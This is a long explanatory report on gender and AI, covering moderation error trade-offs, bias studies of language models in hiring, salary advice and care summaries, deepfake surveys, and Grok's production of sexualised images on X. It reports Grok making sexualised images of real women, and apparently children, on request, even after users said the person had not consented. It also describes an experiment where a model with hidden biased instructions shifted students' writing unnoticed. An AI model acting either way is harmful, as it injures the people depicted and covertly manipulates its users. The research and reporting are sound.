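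Some abuse stays up because the rules allow it. In January 2025, Meta removed a passage from its policy that had banned references to "women as household objects or property", Dotto reports. A classifier that leaves up such a post now follows the policy, even if the post does the woman it targets as much harm as before. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, justified the wider changes by saying that the company was making "too many mistakes" and getting in the way of free expression. According to MediaLaws, Meta still scans automatically for the most serious violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation. It also requires more than one reviewer to agree before removing some posts, and has started to use large language models as a second check. These steps should reduce wrongful removals, but Meta will probably miss more abuse as a result.

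### Choosing between the two errors

A platform can't simply set its software to catch all abuse, as a hypothetical example shows. Out of 100,000 posts, 1,000 are gendered abuse and 99,000 are harmless. The platform removes every post that its software scores above a threshold.

| Removal threshold | Abusive posts removed | Abusive posts missed | Harmless posts removed | Share of removals that are correct |
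|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 540 | 460 | 99 | 85% |
| 0.7 | 750 | 250 | 990 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 4,950 | 15% |

At the middle threshold of 0.7, the software removes only 1 percent of harmless posts, but there are so many harmless posts that they still make up more than half of all removals. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 removes about four more harmless posts for each additional abusive post caught, and lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 removes about 26 more.

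A higher detection rate is therefore hard to judge without the rate of wrongful removals. Detection could rise from 54 to 75 percent because the classifier has improved, which need not increase wrongful removals, or because someone lowered the threshold, as in the table.

The platform could delete posts that score above 0.9, send those between 0.7 and 0.9 to a reviewer, and let users decide whether to hide anything between 0.5 and 0.7 from their own messages. A lower threshold also makes more sense for threats than for insults, because a missed threat can do more damage. Human review costs money, though, and in this example reviewers would have to check 1,101 posts to find 210 abusive ones.

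An average error rate can also hide a difference between women and men. Suppose each sex wrote half of the harmless posts, and 700 of the 990 wrongful removals at the middle threshold were posts by women. The software would wrongly remove 1.4 percent of women's harmless posts and 0.6 percent of men's. This could easily happen if women more often quote the abuse they receive or write about breast cancer. Lowering the threshold to protect women from abuse would then also remove more of women's own posts. A platform can check for this by having people review a random sample of posts, including ones the software left up, and counting both kinds of error separately for women and men in each language.

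## How language models treat women and men

Large language models can treat women and men differently in more ways than moderation software can, because they produce text instead of sorting what people have written. A model may choose one applicant over another, suggest a lower salary or leave an illness out of a summary. Most of the tests described here date from 2025 and 2026. Some found bias against women and others bias against men, sometimes in the same model.

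### Where bias enters

A language model first learns to predict the next word in its training text. If nurses in that text are usually "she", the model will usually continue a sentence about a nurse with "she". In 2024, UNESCO, the UN agency for education and culture, documented such patterns in older models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. According to the summary in *Reinforcing intensive motherhood*, the models associated women with home, family, children and marriage, and men with business, income and careers.

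UN Women's 2026 claims need checking before they are used as an update. The 44 percent figure comes from the Berkeley list of known bias cases, not from tests of current models. The agency's story of the male doctor and female nurse is based on a single request, but a larger test supports it. In *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026), 100 people wrote 640 short texts, which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote in another style. When a text didn't indicate someone's gender, the models often added a stereotypical one, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For a neutral term like "healthcare worker", they added "he" more often than "she".

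After this training, developers fine-tune the model. People compare possible answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer, so the raters' ideas about women and men affect the model too. Developers also train models to refuse some requests or handle them cautiously. This safety training can itself lead a model to treat women and men differently, for example if it makes the model more cautious about violence against women than about violence against men.

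The prompt can also affect whether a model favors women or men. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, asked a small version of Llama 3.1 whether a man or an equally qualified woman should get a job interview. It chose the woman in 41 percent of cases. That figure fell to 11 percent when the prompt told the model to be disagreeable, and rose above 95 percent when it told the model to be very open to new experiences. An employer could shift the result this much without intending to favor either gender.

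### How fine-tuning can reverse a stereotype

Suppose a model makes the engineer in a story a woman 20 percent of the time, so the odds are 1 to 4. Raters prefer stories with women engineers. In the standard mathematical description of this kind of fine-tuning,

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where r is the reward for an answer and β controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. A higher reward for women engineers thus multiplies the odds of getting one. If the odds double, 33 percent of the engineers are women, and the stereotype is weaker. If they rise fourfold, the split is even. If they rise eightfold, 67 percent are women, and the original imbalance has reversed.

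If the same eightfold increase in the odds of being a woman also applied to nurses, the share of women among them would rise from 90 percent to almost 99 percent. Most characters in both jobs would then be women, but nurses would still be women more often than engineers.

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found much the same pattern in real models. The researchers generated 7,950 stories with each of ten models, and typically 65 to more than 80 percent of the characters were women. The ranking of occupations from most female to most male still matched human stereotypes. Fine-tuning is a plausible explanation, but outsiders can rarely test it on commercial models because companies seldom release the versions that existed before fine-tuning.

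### Ten models, 20 pairs of phrases

The broadest recent comparison is *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026), which covers ten models released by nine companies between April 2025 and June 2026. An earlier study by Fulgu and Capraro covered only OpenAI's GPT models and found that they often attributed stereotypically masculine phrases to girls but rarely attributed feminine phrases to boys. Bolzoni and Capraro tested whether other companies' models do the same.

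The researchers used 20 pairs of phrases written in the style of a young child, with spelling mistakes. In one pair, the child's favourite toy is a doll in one phrase and a Superman action figure in the other. Three of the pairs were controls that stated the writer's gender. For each phrase, the researchers asked each model ten times to imagine the writer and give a name, age and gender.

They counted "girl" as 1, "boy" as 0 and "non-binary" as 0.5. A phrase's inclusivity index is the average distance between the answers and the stereotypical answer:

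I = mean(|stereotypical response − actual response|)

The stereotypical answer for the doll phrase is 1. If a model answered "girl" eight times, "boy" once and "non-binary" once, the distances would add up to 0 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the index would be 1.5 / 10 = 0.15. The index ranges from 0, when every answer fits the stereotype, to 1, when every answer contradicts it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.311 across the 20 feminine phrases and 0.013 across the 20 masculine ones. With 200 answers for each group, this is equivalent to about 62 answers attributing feminine phrases to boys and about three attributing masculine phrases to girls. The difference of 0.298 is 3.2 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

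| Model | Index, feminine phrases | Index, masculine phrases | Extra acceptance of abusing a man | Extra acceptance of torturing a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.158 | 0.198 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.075 | 0.085 | 1.68 | 0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.065 | 0.275 | 5.52 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.311 | 0.013 | 2.13 | 0.26 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.158 | 0.391 | 0.66 | 1.36 |
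| GPT-5.5 | 0.098 | 0.093 | 5.06 | 4.22 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.160 | 0.135 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.315 | 0.038 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 6.00 | 1.80 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.115 | 0.120 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 attributed masculine phrases to girls significantly more often than feminine phrases to boys. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen showed the opposite pattern, and the remaining five models showed no significant difference. Claude Sonnet's result was no longer significant without the control phrases, and a stricter threshold to account for testing ten models would leave only the Gemini and Mistral results significant.

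A model can also pass this comparison while heavily stereotyping both sexes. GPT-5.5 had almost the same index for both sets of phrases, but more than 90 percent of its answers fit the stereotype.

### Abuse, torture and a nuclear apocalypse

In a second task, shown in the last two columns of the table, Bolzoni and Capraro asked the models whether it is acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Each model answered all four versions 50 times on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

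Six models rated abusing a man as significantly more acceptable than abusing a woman. GPT-5.5's average acceptability rating was 6.10 for the man and 1.04 for the woman. Claude Fable 5 had a much smaller gap, with averages of 5.06 and 4.79. Mistral's ratings differed significantly only for torture. Three models gave the same rating for both sexes every time: Llama and Copilot rated the abuse unacceptable, always answering 1, while DeepSeek rated it acceptable, always answering 7.

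The average gap was 2.13 points for abuse and 0.78 for torture. This suggests that the models react partly to the association of abuse with violence against women, since a general preference for protecting women should affect torture just as much. Claude Fable 5 also declined to answer 16 of the 50 questions about abusing a woman and none of those about abusing a man. People also tend to be more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman in such experiments, so the models may have learned this attitude from their training text.

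People do not ask chatbots for permission to torture someone to save the world, so the task does not show how GPT-5.5 would answer a man who says his partner hits him, or whether anyone would act on its answer. Repeating a question 50 times shows how consistently a model answers it, but not whether the answer would be the same if the question were worded differently or asked in another language.

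### Whether models are harsher on men

Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) used more realistic requests in *Harsher on Male?*. They wrote 1,298 scenarios in which the narrator has behaved badly and asks for an opinion. In one, a beekeeper spends money meant for winter sugar on something else and tells their partner to trust their vision. Each scenario has two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". Ten models answered both versions, and one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, scored all the answers for harshness, empathy and blame.

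In conflicts between couples, the models placed the full blame on men 23 percentage points more often than on women. GPT-5.4, for example, did so 90 percent of the time for men and 68 percent for women. Answers to women contained more empathy, by 9 points. All ten models leaned in this direction. The results barely changed when GPT-5.4 was used as the scorer instead, and three human readers who did not know the narrator's gender broadly agreed with the scores.

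The couples test changes the gender of both the narrator and the partner, so its result could mean that the models are harsher on men, more protective of women, or both. In conflicts at work or in public, only the narrator's gender changed, and the difference in full blame fell to about 6 points. This smaller difference is better evidence of harshness towards men, although insecurity and communication are also less relevant when a model responds to a public conflict.

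Physical danger does not explain the gap in full blame well. If men who mistreat women are more dangerous on average, that might justify some extra caution about violence, but the gap was smaller for minor violence (19 points) than for invasions of privacy, such as reading a partner's private messages (26 points).

Si and colleagues also compared versions of Qwen3, a family of open models, before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning often made the answers more punitive towards men. This is more direct evidence that fine-tuning can create or increase a bias, though only for one family. Larger models had wider gaps, and letting a model reason at length before answering did not reliably narrow them.

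### Choosing between job applicants

In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a maker of recruitment software, must face claims that its screening tools discriminate against women, Black applicants and older workers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) mention the case in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, which presents one of the largest paired tests of language models as recruiters. They took about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented applicants who differed only in name. For each applicant separately, the model had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering an interview.

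GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured men. Out of 48,048 pairs, it answered yes only to the man in 1,750 and only to the woman in 827, a difference of 1.92 percentage points. Of the twelve later models, ten favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 percentage points, and two showed no significant difference, including GPT-5.4-mini, the newest OpenAI model tested. This is consistent with fine-tuning first reversing an old bias and then largely removing it, but the trend is uncertain because only one model was from 2023.

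Other studies also found an advantage for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese applications. Women scored 0.16 points higher than men with identical applications, a small effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation of the differences within pairs. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older systems such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Women were 14 percent more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, but most of the models offered them less pay. The largest gap was in consulting, where one model offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Across all industries, that model's gap was under 3 cents.

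Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi gave six small open models 332,044 advertisements from an Indian government job site and made them choose between "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" for each one. Most models favoured men, but how often they chose the woman ranged from 1.4 percent for Ministral to 87.3 percent for Gemma. When the researchers adjusted the models to choose women half the time, most still tended to recommend women for lower-paid jobs.

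The form of the question probably explains much of this contrast. A recruiter who considers applicants one at a time can interview both a man and a woman with the same qualifications, so a slight preference changes only a few borderline decisions. When a model must choose between two applicants who differ only in gender, the same slight preference can decide nearly every case. Forced choices reveal stereotypes well, but their percentages greatly overstate how often a real applicant would lose an interview because of gender.

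The wording of the advertisement also affects the scores. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared assertive, competitive advertisements with ones that stressed cooperation. Women averaged 6.72 out of 10 for the assertive advertisements and 7.53 for the cooperative ones. Men averaged 6.85 and 7.11, a difference that was not statistically significant. Women scored slightly below men with assertive wording and clearly above them with cooperative wording, so a study that used only one style could have reported a bias in either direction.

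Models from the same period can also differ in which gender they favor. *FAIRE* (2025) had models rank résumés, and GPT-4o placed women higher on average, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet placed men higher.

### Salary advice

A model that treats women and men equally as applicants may still give them different advice. For *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 86,000 requests for help negotiating a job offer. In their main test, four models received the same qualifications with either a man's or a woman's name and pronouns. All four advised men to ask for more money than women. The difference ranged from $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, or between 0.14 and 0.56 standard deviations.

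The models also ranked 25 things to negotiate for. The odds of remote work ranking higher were 2.3 times as great for women as for men, and the ratio for parental leave was similar. They gave men more encouragement to ask for company shares and help with moving. The pattern closely followed what 500 American adults associated with breadwinners and caregivers.

These prompts did not mention children or preferences, so gender was the models' only basis for tailoring advice. Relying on gender can produce useful advice for the women who do want flexible hours more than shares, but it produces worse advice for a father who wants parental leave. Born and colleagues did not test whether people follow the advice or end up earning less. A user who gives no name or other clue to gender would presumably avoid most of the effect.

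Several models appear in more than one of these studies, which makes it possible to compare the same model across tasks.

| Model | Screening for US jobs (Gao and colleagues) | Scoring in Japan (*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*) | Salary advice (Born and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No significant difference | Favours women | Higher for men |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Favours women | No significant difference | Higher for men |
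| GPT-5.4-mini | No significant difference | Not tested | Higher for men |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not tested | Favours women | Higher for men |

A company that audits a model for bias in hiring therefore learns little about bias in its salary advice. One explanation is that developers have worked hardest on the obvious question of whom to hire, while their models still reproduce the pay gap in their training text when asked to suggest a salary. The studies are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

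### Reference letters

Gendered wording appears in reference letters as well as job advertisements. The review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* describes a study in which GPT-3.5 wrote letters that stressed assertiveness and achievement more for men, and warmth more for women. Of the 16 studies of gender bias in the review, 15 found some. However, many tested older models, and researchers who find no bias may be less likely to publish.

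Newer evidence is more mixed. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found no general difference in assertive or cooperative wording between the German résumés that models wrote for women and those they wrote for men. A résumé leaves less room for such language than a letter does, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the one for letters.

Letters written by people also contain gendered wording. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) removed names, pronouns and similar clues from 8,992 letters for an American medical training programme. They trained software to guess each applicant's gender, and it was right up to 68 percent of the time. Guessing "man" every time would have done slightly better, because 69 percent of the letters were about men. The researchers put more weight on a measure that counts both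 sexes equally, and they report that the software beat chance on it. Words such as "emotional" and "humanitarian" pointed to women. Hiding an applicant's name may therefore not hide their gender from a model that reads the letter.

### Care notes and medical advice

Social workers in Britain already use language models to shorten long case records. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took real notes on 617 older people in London and made a female and a male version of each. Two 2024 models, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, then summarised both versions.

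Llama 3 showed no significant difference between its summaries for men and women. Gemma used about 5 percent more words about physical health and 8 percent more about mental health for men than for women. It more often described men as having a "complex" medical history and women as coping "despite" their problems. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". The models rarely invented diagnoses, so the problem was mostly that Gemma left out information about women's health.

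The average differences are modest, but councils in England decide on care according to need, and a busy manager may read only the summary. The summaries could plausibly lead to women receiving less care, which would turn a representational harm into an allocative one. The study did not test whether this happens, and there would normally also be an in-person assessment. A council could avoid this particular problem by choosing Llama 3, although another study found that Llama 3 showed more gender bias than other models when summarising Wikipedia articles.

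The evidence on medical advice is less clear. In the test described earlier, GPT-4, a model from 2023, ranked anxiety higher when a patient with a blood clot was a woman. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) examined a newer service that tells people how urgently they need a doctor. They varied the patient's sex, race and other details in 60 cases and found that sex had no significant effect on the 960 answers they collected.

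The researchers warn that each group had too few serious errors to rule out a difference large enough to matter. They also found a larger problem that affected both sexes. The service failed to send patients to the emergency department in 52 percent of its answers about emergencies, although these covered only two conditions, asthma and a complication of diabetes.

### Whether biased text changes what people write

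All these tests measure a model's output, but whether that output matters depends on what people do with it. The best-known evidence is a study by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, in which people wrote about social issues with an assistant that suggested words. *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) reports the study's main result as being that biased suggestions moved people's own attitudes towards the assistant's position, and that most of them did not notice. The study covered social issues in general, so it shows that such influence is possible but not how far it extends to gender.

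To test the effect of gender, Hossain and colleagues asked 123 university students to each write a career plan for a fictional graduate, based on a biography. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns, and each student received one. Some students had no AI help, some used a model instructed to ignore stereotypes, and some used the same model with hidden instructions to follow them. The researchers measured the share of sentences that described the graduate as independent or ambitious.

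| Help from AI | Ambitious sentences, male graduate | Ambitious sentences, female graduate | Gap | Plans with a stereotypical job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 63% | 12 points | 45% |
| Neutral model | 68% | 64% | 3 points | 39% |
| Biased model | 72% | 48% | 24 points | 71% |

The biased model mainly changed what students wrote about women. Of the plans for women written with its help, 70 percent recommended a job held mostly by women, compared with 15 percent of those written with the neutral model. None of the 42 students who used the biased model reported anything unusual about its suggestions.

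The experiment is good evidence that people can pass on a model's bias without realising it. But the researchers made the model biased on purpose, and its own essays had a gap of 34 points, compared with 2 points for the neutral version. An ordinary assistant would probably have a much smaller effect. The neutral model might have reduced the students' stereotypes, since its gap was smaller than the gap without AI, but with about 20 essays in each group this could easily be chance. The neutral model treated women and men equally, but it recommended mostly male occupations to both.

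Correcting a model's gender bias may not be enough to remove bias from what people write with it. Hossain and colleagues cite an experiment by Baumler and Daumé in which a model suggested words that went against stereotypes, but people still wrote stereotypical stories.

### Who uses AI

People who don't use AI avoid its bad advice but also miss its benefits. *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) combined 18 studies of more than 140,000 people and found that women were roughly a fifth to a quarter less likely than men to use tools such as ChatGPT. The gap appeared in nearly every region and occupation.

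These observations are old for such a fast-growing technology. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Harvard found that, among users whose first names suggest a gender, the share with typically female names rose from 37 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent in July 2025. The gender gap in who uses ChatGPT may therefore have closed, although women and men could still differ in how much they use it, whether they use it at work and which other tools they try.

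### Whose jobs are exposed

Claims that AI threatens women's jobs more than men's rest largely on forecasts. The International Labour Organization's *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025) estimated which tasks AI could perform and how many people work in the affected occupations. In high-income countries, 9.6 percent of women's jobs were in the most exposed category, compared with 3.5 percent of men's. Worldwide, the figures were 4.7 and 2.4 percent. Much of the difference comes from office and secretarial work, which women are more likely to do.

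A job is exposed if AI could do many of its tasks, but an employer may still keep the job. A secretary who spends less time on letters, for example, may take on other work. The estimate also depends on what AI could do when it was made, and AI has improved greatly since early 2025. Software development, a mostly male field, has changed especially quickly.

Observed job losses are harder to divide by sex. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Older workers were mostly unaffected. The affected groups included software developers, who are mostly men, and customer service staff, who are mostly women. The main result compares age groups, so it does not show whether women have lost more work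 to AI than men.

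## Sexual deepfakes and the rules against them

A sexual deepfake shows a real, recognisable person naked or in a sexual act, without that person's consent. *AI Tech Abuse* (Henry, 2026) describes three kinds of tool that produce them. Nudifiers turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. Deepfake generators alter existing recordings, for example by swapping faces. General image generators make new pictures from a written description or a reference photo.

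### Why the images became cheap

The makers of the first sexual deepfakes, in 2017, had to collect many pictures of one person, train software on that face and wait hours for a short video, so most victims were celebrities with plenty of footage online.

Image generators moved the work of training to the developer. The developer adds random noise to a huge number of captioned pictures and trains the model to remove it, using the captions as a guide. The trained model can produce a new picture from noise, or replace part of an existing photo, without any training on the person shown. The developer pays for the training once, and each user pays a few cents or nothing. Matlach, Oehmig and von Bredow (2026), in *Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) Abuse*, note that making highly realistic images now takes minimal technical expertise. One holiday photo is enough, so anyone with a social media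 profile can become a victim.

### Where the images can be stopped

The developer of a model can remove sexual pictures from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests and check each picture before the user sees it. The first step matters because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a public dataset that developers had used for well-known image generators turned out in 2023 to contain hundreds of pictures of child sexual abuse. But a developer can't recall a model that people have already copied. Skeadas (2026), in *Generative AI fuels alarming surge in intimate image abuse*, points out that users can download open models, run them on their own computers and adapt them for this kind of abuse.

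Most nudifiers are websites and apps that depend on other companies for hosting and distribution. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 nudifier websites that together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or delivery services to 62 of them. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, reported that Google's app store had 55 apps capable of nudifying people and Apple's had 47. Together they had more than 700 million downloads, although many of the apps were general photo or video tools that also have harmless uses.

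Payment processors and other service providers also have some influence. Civitai, a site where people share image models, banned content showing real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment processors and others. The same month, MrDeepFakes, then the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed after a service provider dropped it. Search engines can make the material harder to find. Google said in 2024 that ranking changes had cut exposure to explicit images by more than 70 percent in searches for such material about named people.

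A determined person with an open model can avoid all these obstacles, but many perpetrators are probably less determined. In a survey described below, the most common reasons for making sexual deepfakes were trying out the technology and showing off. People with these motives may give up if the app is no longer in the store.

### Where the 99 percent comes from

Campaigners often say that 99 percent of the people in sexual deepfakes are women. The figure comes from a 2023 report by Home Security Heroes, a website about identity-theft protection. The report counted 95,820 deepfake videos online and classed 98 percent of them as pornographic. It also found that 94 percent of the people in the pornographic videos worked in entertainment.

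In 2019 Deeptrace, a deepfake detection company, found 14,678 deepfake videos, 96 percent of them pornographic. On the five pornographic deepfake sites it analysed, all the people shown were women. The deepfakes it found on YouTube were not pornographic, and most of the people in them were men.

Both counts cover publicly available videos, mostly on sites with a largely male audience. They are good evidence that public deepfake pornography almost always depicts women, but weak evidence about images shared privately, such as a nude picture in a class group chat or an image that a blackmailer sends only to the victim. They also predate most of today's nudifiers and image generators. They therefore don't show that 99 percent of all victims are women.

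### Men report more of it, women report worse effects

The best recent survey found a very different pattern, with men reporting more abuse than women. Researchers led by RMIT University in Melbourne asked more than 7,200 adults in Australia, the UK and the United States about images made or altered with AI. According to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026), 7 percent had experienced at least one form of abuse since turning 18: someone had made such an image of them without consent, shared one or threatened to. The rate was 10.2 percent for men and 3.8 percent for women. Young people, people with disabilities and people from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds also reported more abuse, according to The Queenslander's *AI technology concerns grow with new study into image abuse* (2026). Google, whose search engine and app store the findings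 concern, helped to pay for the study, and its staff took part in the wider project.

Chance can't explain a gap of that size between men and women, but other things might. A survey counts only victims who know they are victims. Henry, the lead author, told the Queenslander that some people never learn that such an image exists, and this may be more common for women if men make pictures of them for private use. Men are the main victims of financial sexual extortion, and offenders can now threaten them with fake pictures. Careless answers also matter more when the true rate is low. If 2% of men ticked "yes" without reading the question, they would account for about a fifth of the male rate.

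*Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 3.2 percent of respondents in the same project admitted making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes. The rate ranged from 2.6 percent in the United States to 6.1 percent in the UK. Men and younger adults were more likely to admit it. The most common targets were current or former sexual partners. Among people who had shared such images, 56 percent had shared one of a man and 41 percent one of a woman.

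This fits the finding that many victims are men, but it comes from a small group, at most about 230 people, recruited through the same commercial panels. People may also be more willing to admit to a prank on a male friend than to revenge on a former girlfriend. Sharers most often said they did it for fun or as a joke, though 26 percent said they wanted to destroy the person's reputation and 20 percent said they did it for money.

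Earlier surveys suggest that the male majority may depend on how researchers ask. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries about real and fake intimate images, and found that 22.6 percent had experienced some form of abuse, with similar rates for women and men. Only 2.2 percent said that someone had generated a fake intimate image of them. The rise to 7 percent in the newer survey does not prove that this abuse has tripled, because that survey covers fewer countries and also counts threats.

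The effects are clearer than the number of victims. In the three-country survey, almost 87 percent of victims reported at least one effect on their health, relationships, work or finances. Women reported more harm than men, including fear for their safety. This survey is also the source of the figure cited earlier from Tech and Social Cohesion, that 51 percent of victims deleted accounts or changed privacy settings. The rates above imply that only about 140 of the victims were women, so a finer breakdown of how women were affected would be uncertain.

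Women also had more reason to fear that strangers would watch sexual deepfakes of them, since 29 percent of men said they had deliberately watched sexual deepfakes, compared with 8 percent of women. Men more often reported amusement or arousal, while women more often reported empathy with the person shown and disgust at the maker.

The phrase "overwhelmingly targets women and girls" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is accurate for public pornography but goes beyond the survey evidence for abuse as a whole. The evidence suggests that women appear in nearly all the public material and suffer more when they are targeted, but that many men, perhaps more men than women, report being victims of private abuse.

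### Classmates

The makers and victims of sexual deepfakes are most likely to know each other in schools. In 2023, in the Spanish town of Almendralejo, boys used an app to make fake nudes of girls at local schools and shared them on WhatsApp. The boys needed no technical skill and no contact with the girls to do this. A youth court later gave 15 minors a year's probation.

How common this is remains uncertain. EducationHQ's *AI has entered online child sexual victimisation space* reports on a nationally representative survey of 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18, which found that AI was involved in more than a quarter of cases of image-based child sexual abuse. At least one in 25 respondents had experienced AI-related sexual victimisation online before turning 18 or had a close friend who had. EducationHQ describes this as "at least one young person in every Year 12 classroom", which is easy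 to misread as one victim per classroom. Because the figure includes victims' close friends, one victim with four close friends could account for five of those respondents.

The survey's full report, *AI and non-AI facilitated online child sexual victimisation* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026), also covers whom young people tell. According to ICMEC Australia's *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking*, they are increasingly turning to AI for help instead of trusted adults or services. That may be better than telling nobody, but a chatbot can't discipline the classmate or remove the picture from a phone.

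In the United States, the Center for Democracy & Technology found in 2024 that 15 percent of high school students knew of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, though many of them may have heard of the same picture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that students who use nudifiers mostly target girls, but its evidence is limited to reports from schools and a study of 17 educators.

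Material involving children also circulates far beyond schools. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) counted 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 that its analysts judged to show realistic child sexual abuse. This is a minimum, because it includes only material that analysts found or people reported.

### What Grok allowed

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X, the social network Musk also controls. At the end of December 2025, Musk announced a feature that let X users edit any picture on the platform with one click. Users could also tag Grok under a woman's photo and ask it to change her clothes, and Grok would post the result in the same conversation, where the woman and her followers could see it.

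Someone using an ordinary nudifier has to find an app, upload a photo, often pay, and then find somewhere to post the result. On X, all of this took one step. Musk's closely connected companies also owned the model, the editing tool and the platform, so they could have stopped the images at several points without anyone else's help.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimated how many sexualised images Grok produced from 29 December to 8 January. The researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million pictures Grok produced in those 11 days, and AI software classed 12,995 of them (65 percent) as photorealistic sexualised images of people. Applied to the total, that share gives about 3 million images, an average of 190 a minute. The researchers judged that 101 pictures in the sample appeared to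 show children, which gives an estimate of 23,338 across all the pictures.

The sample is large enough to estimate the total, but it included only 101 pictures of children, so sampling error alone puts the estimate for children between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. The definition of "sexualised" matters much more than sampling error, because it included anyone in swimwear or underwear and the researchers did not see the original pictures or the users' requests. Some of the 3 million may show invented people, consenting adults or people who were already wearing a bikini. The estimate is therefore not a count of sexual deepfakes, and it doesn't separate women from men.

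Two other analyses from that month supply some of the missing information. The New York Times estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. AI Forensics, a European research group, examined about 20,000 pictures and found that about half showed people in minimal clothing, 81 percent of whom appeared to be women. The estimates cover different dates and use different definitions, but they all indicate a very large number of pictures, mostly of women.

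### What X changed

X first put the responsibility on users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes a statement from early January that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On 9 January X limited the image feature to paying users. Fewer people could then make the images, and those who did were easier to identify, but the change also made undressing strangers in pictures something users could pay for. On 14 January X added technical restrictions on editing pictures to undress people.

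The restrictions did not fully work. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised pictures of people on request, even after users said the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still available on the Grok platform. Pictures can stay online after the company blocks the requests that produced them, so the June report shows a failure to remove material but doesn't by itself show that Grok was still making it.

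The volume probably fell after 14 January, since the easiest requests stopped working. Measuring the fall would require repeating the January sampling with the same definition.

### The investigations

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, a deadline that X met, as RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns* reports. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. When X announced its technical restrictions, Ofcom called them a "welcome development" but continued the investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

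Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline (2026). Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the internet or produces pornography. Ofcom could therefore examine X, where the pictures appeared, but not xAI, which made the model. Later in February, Ofcom announced an audit in which its researchers would use test accounts on X and Grok.

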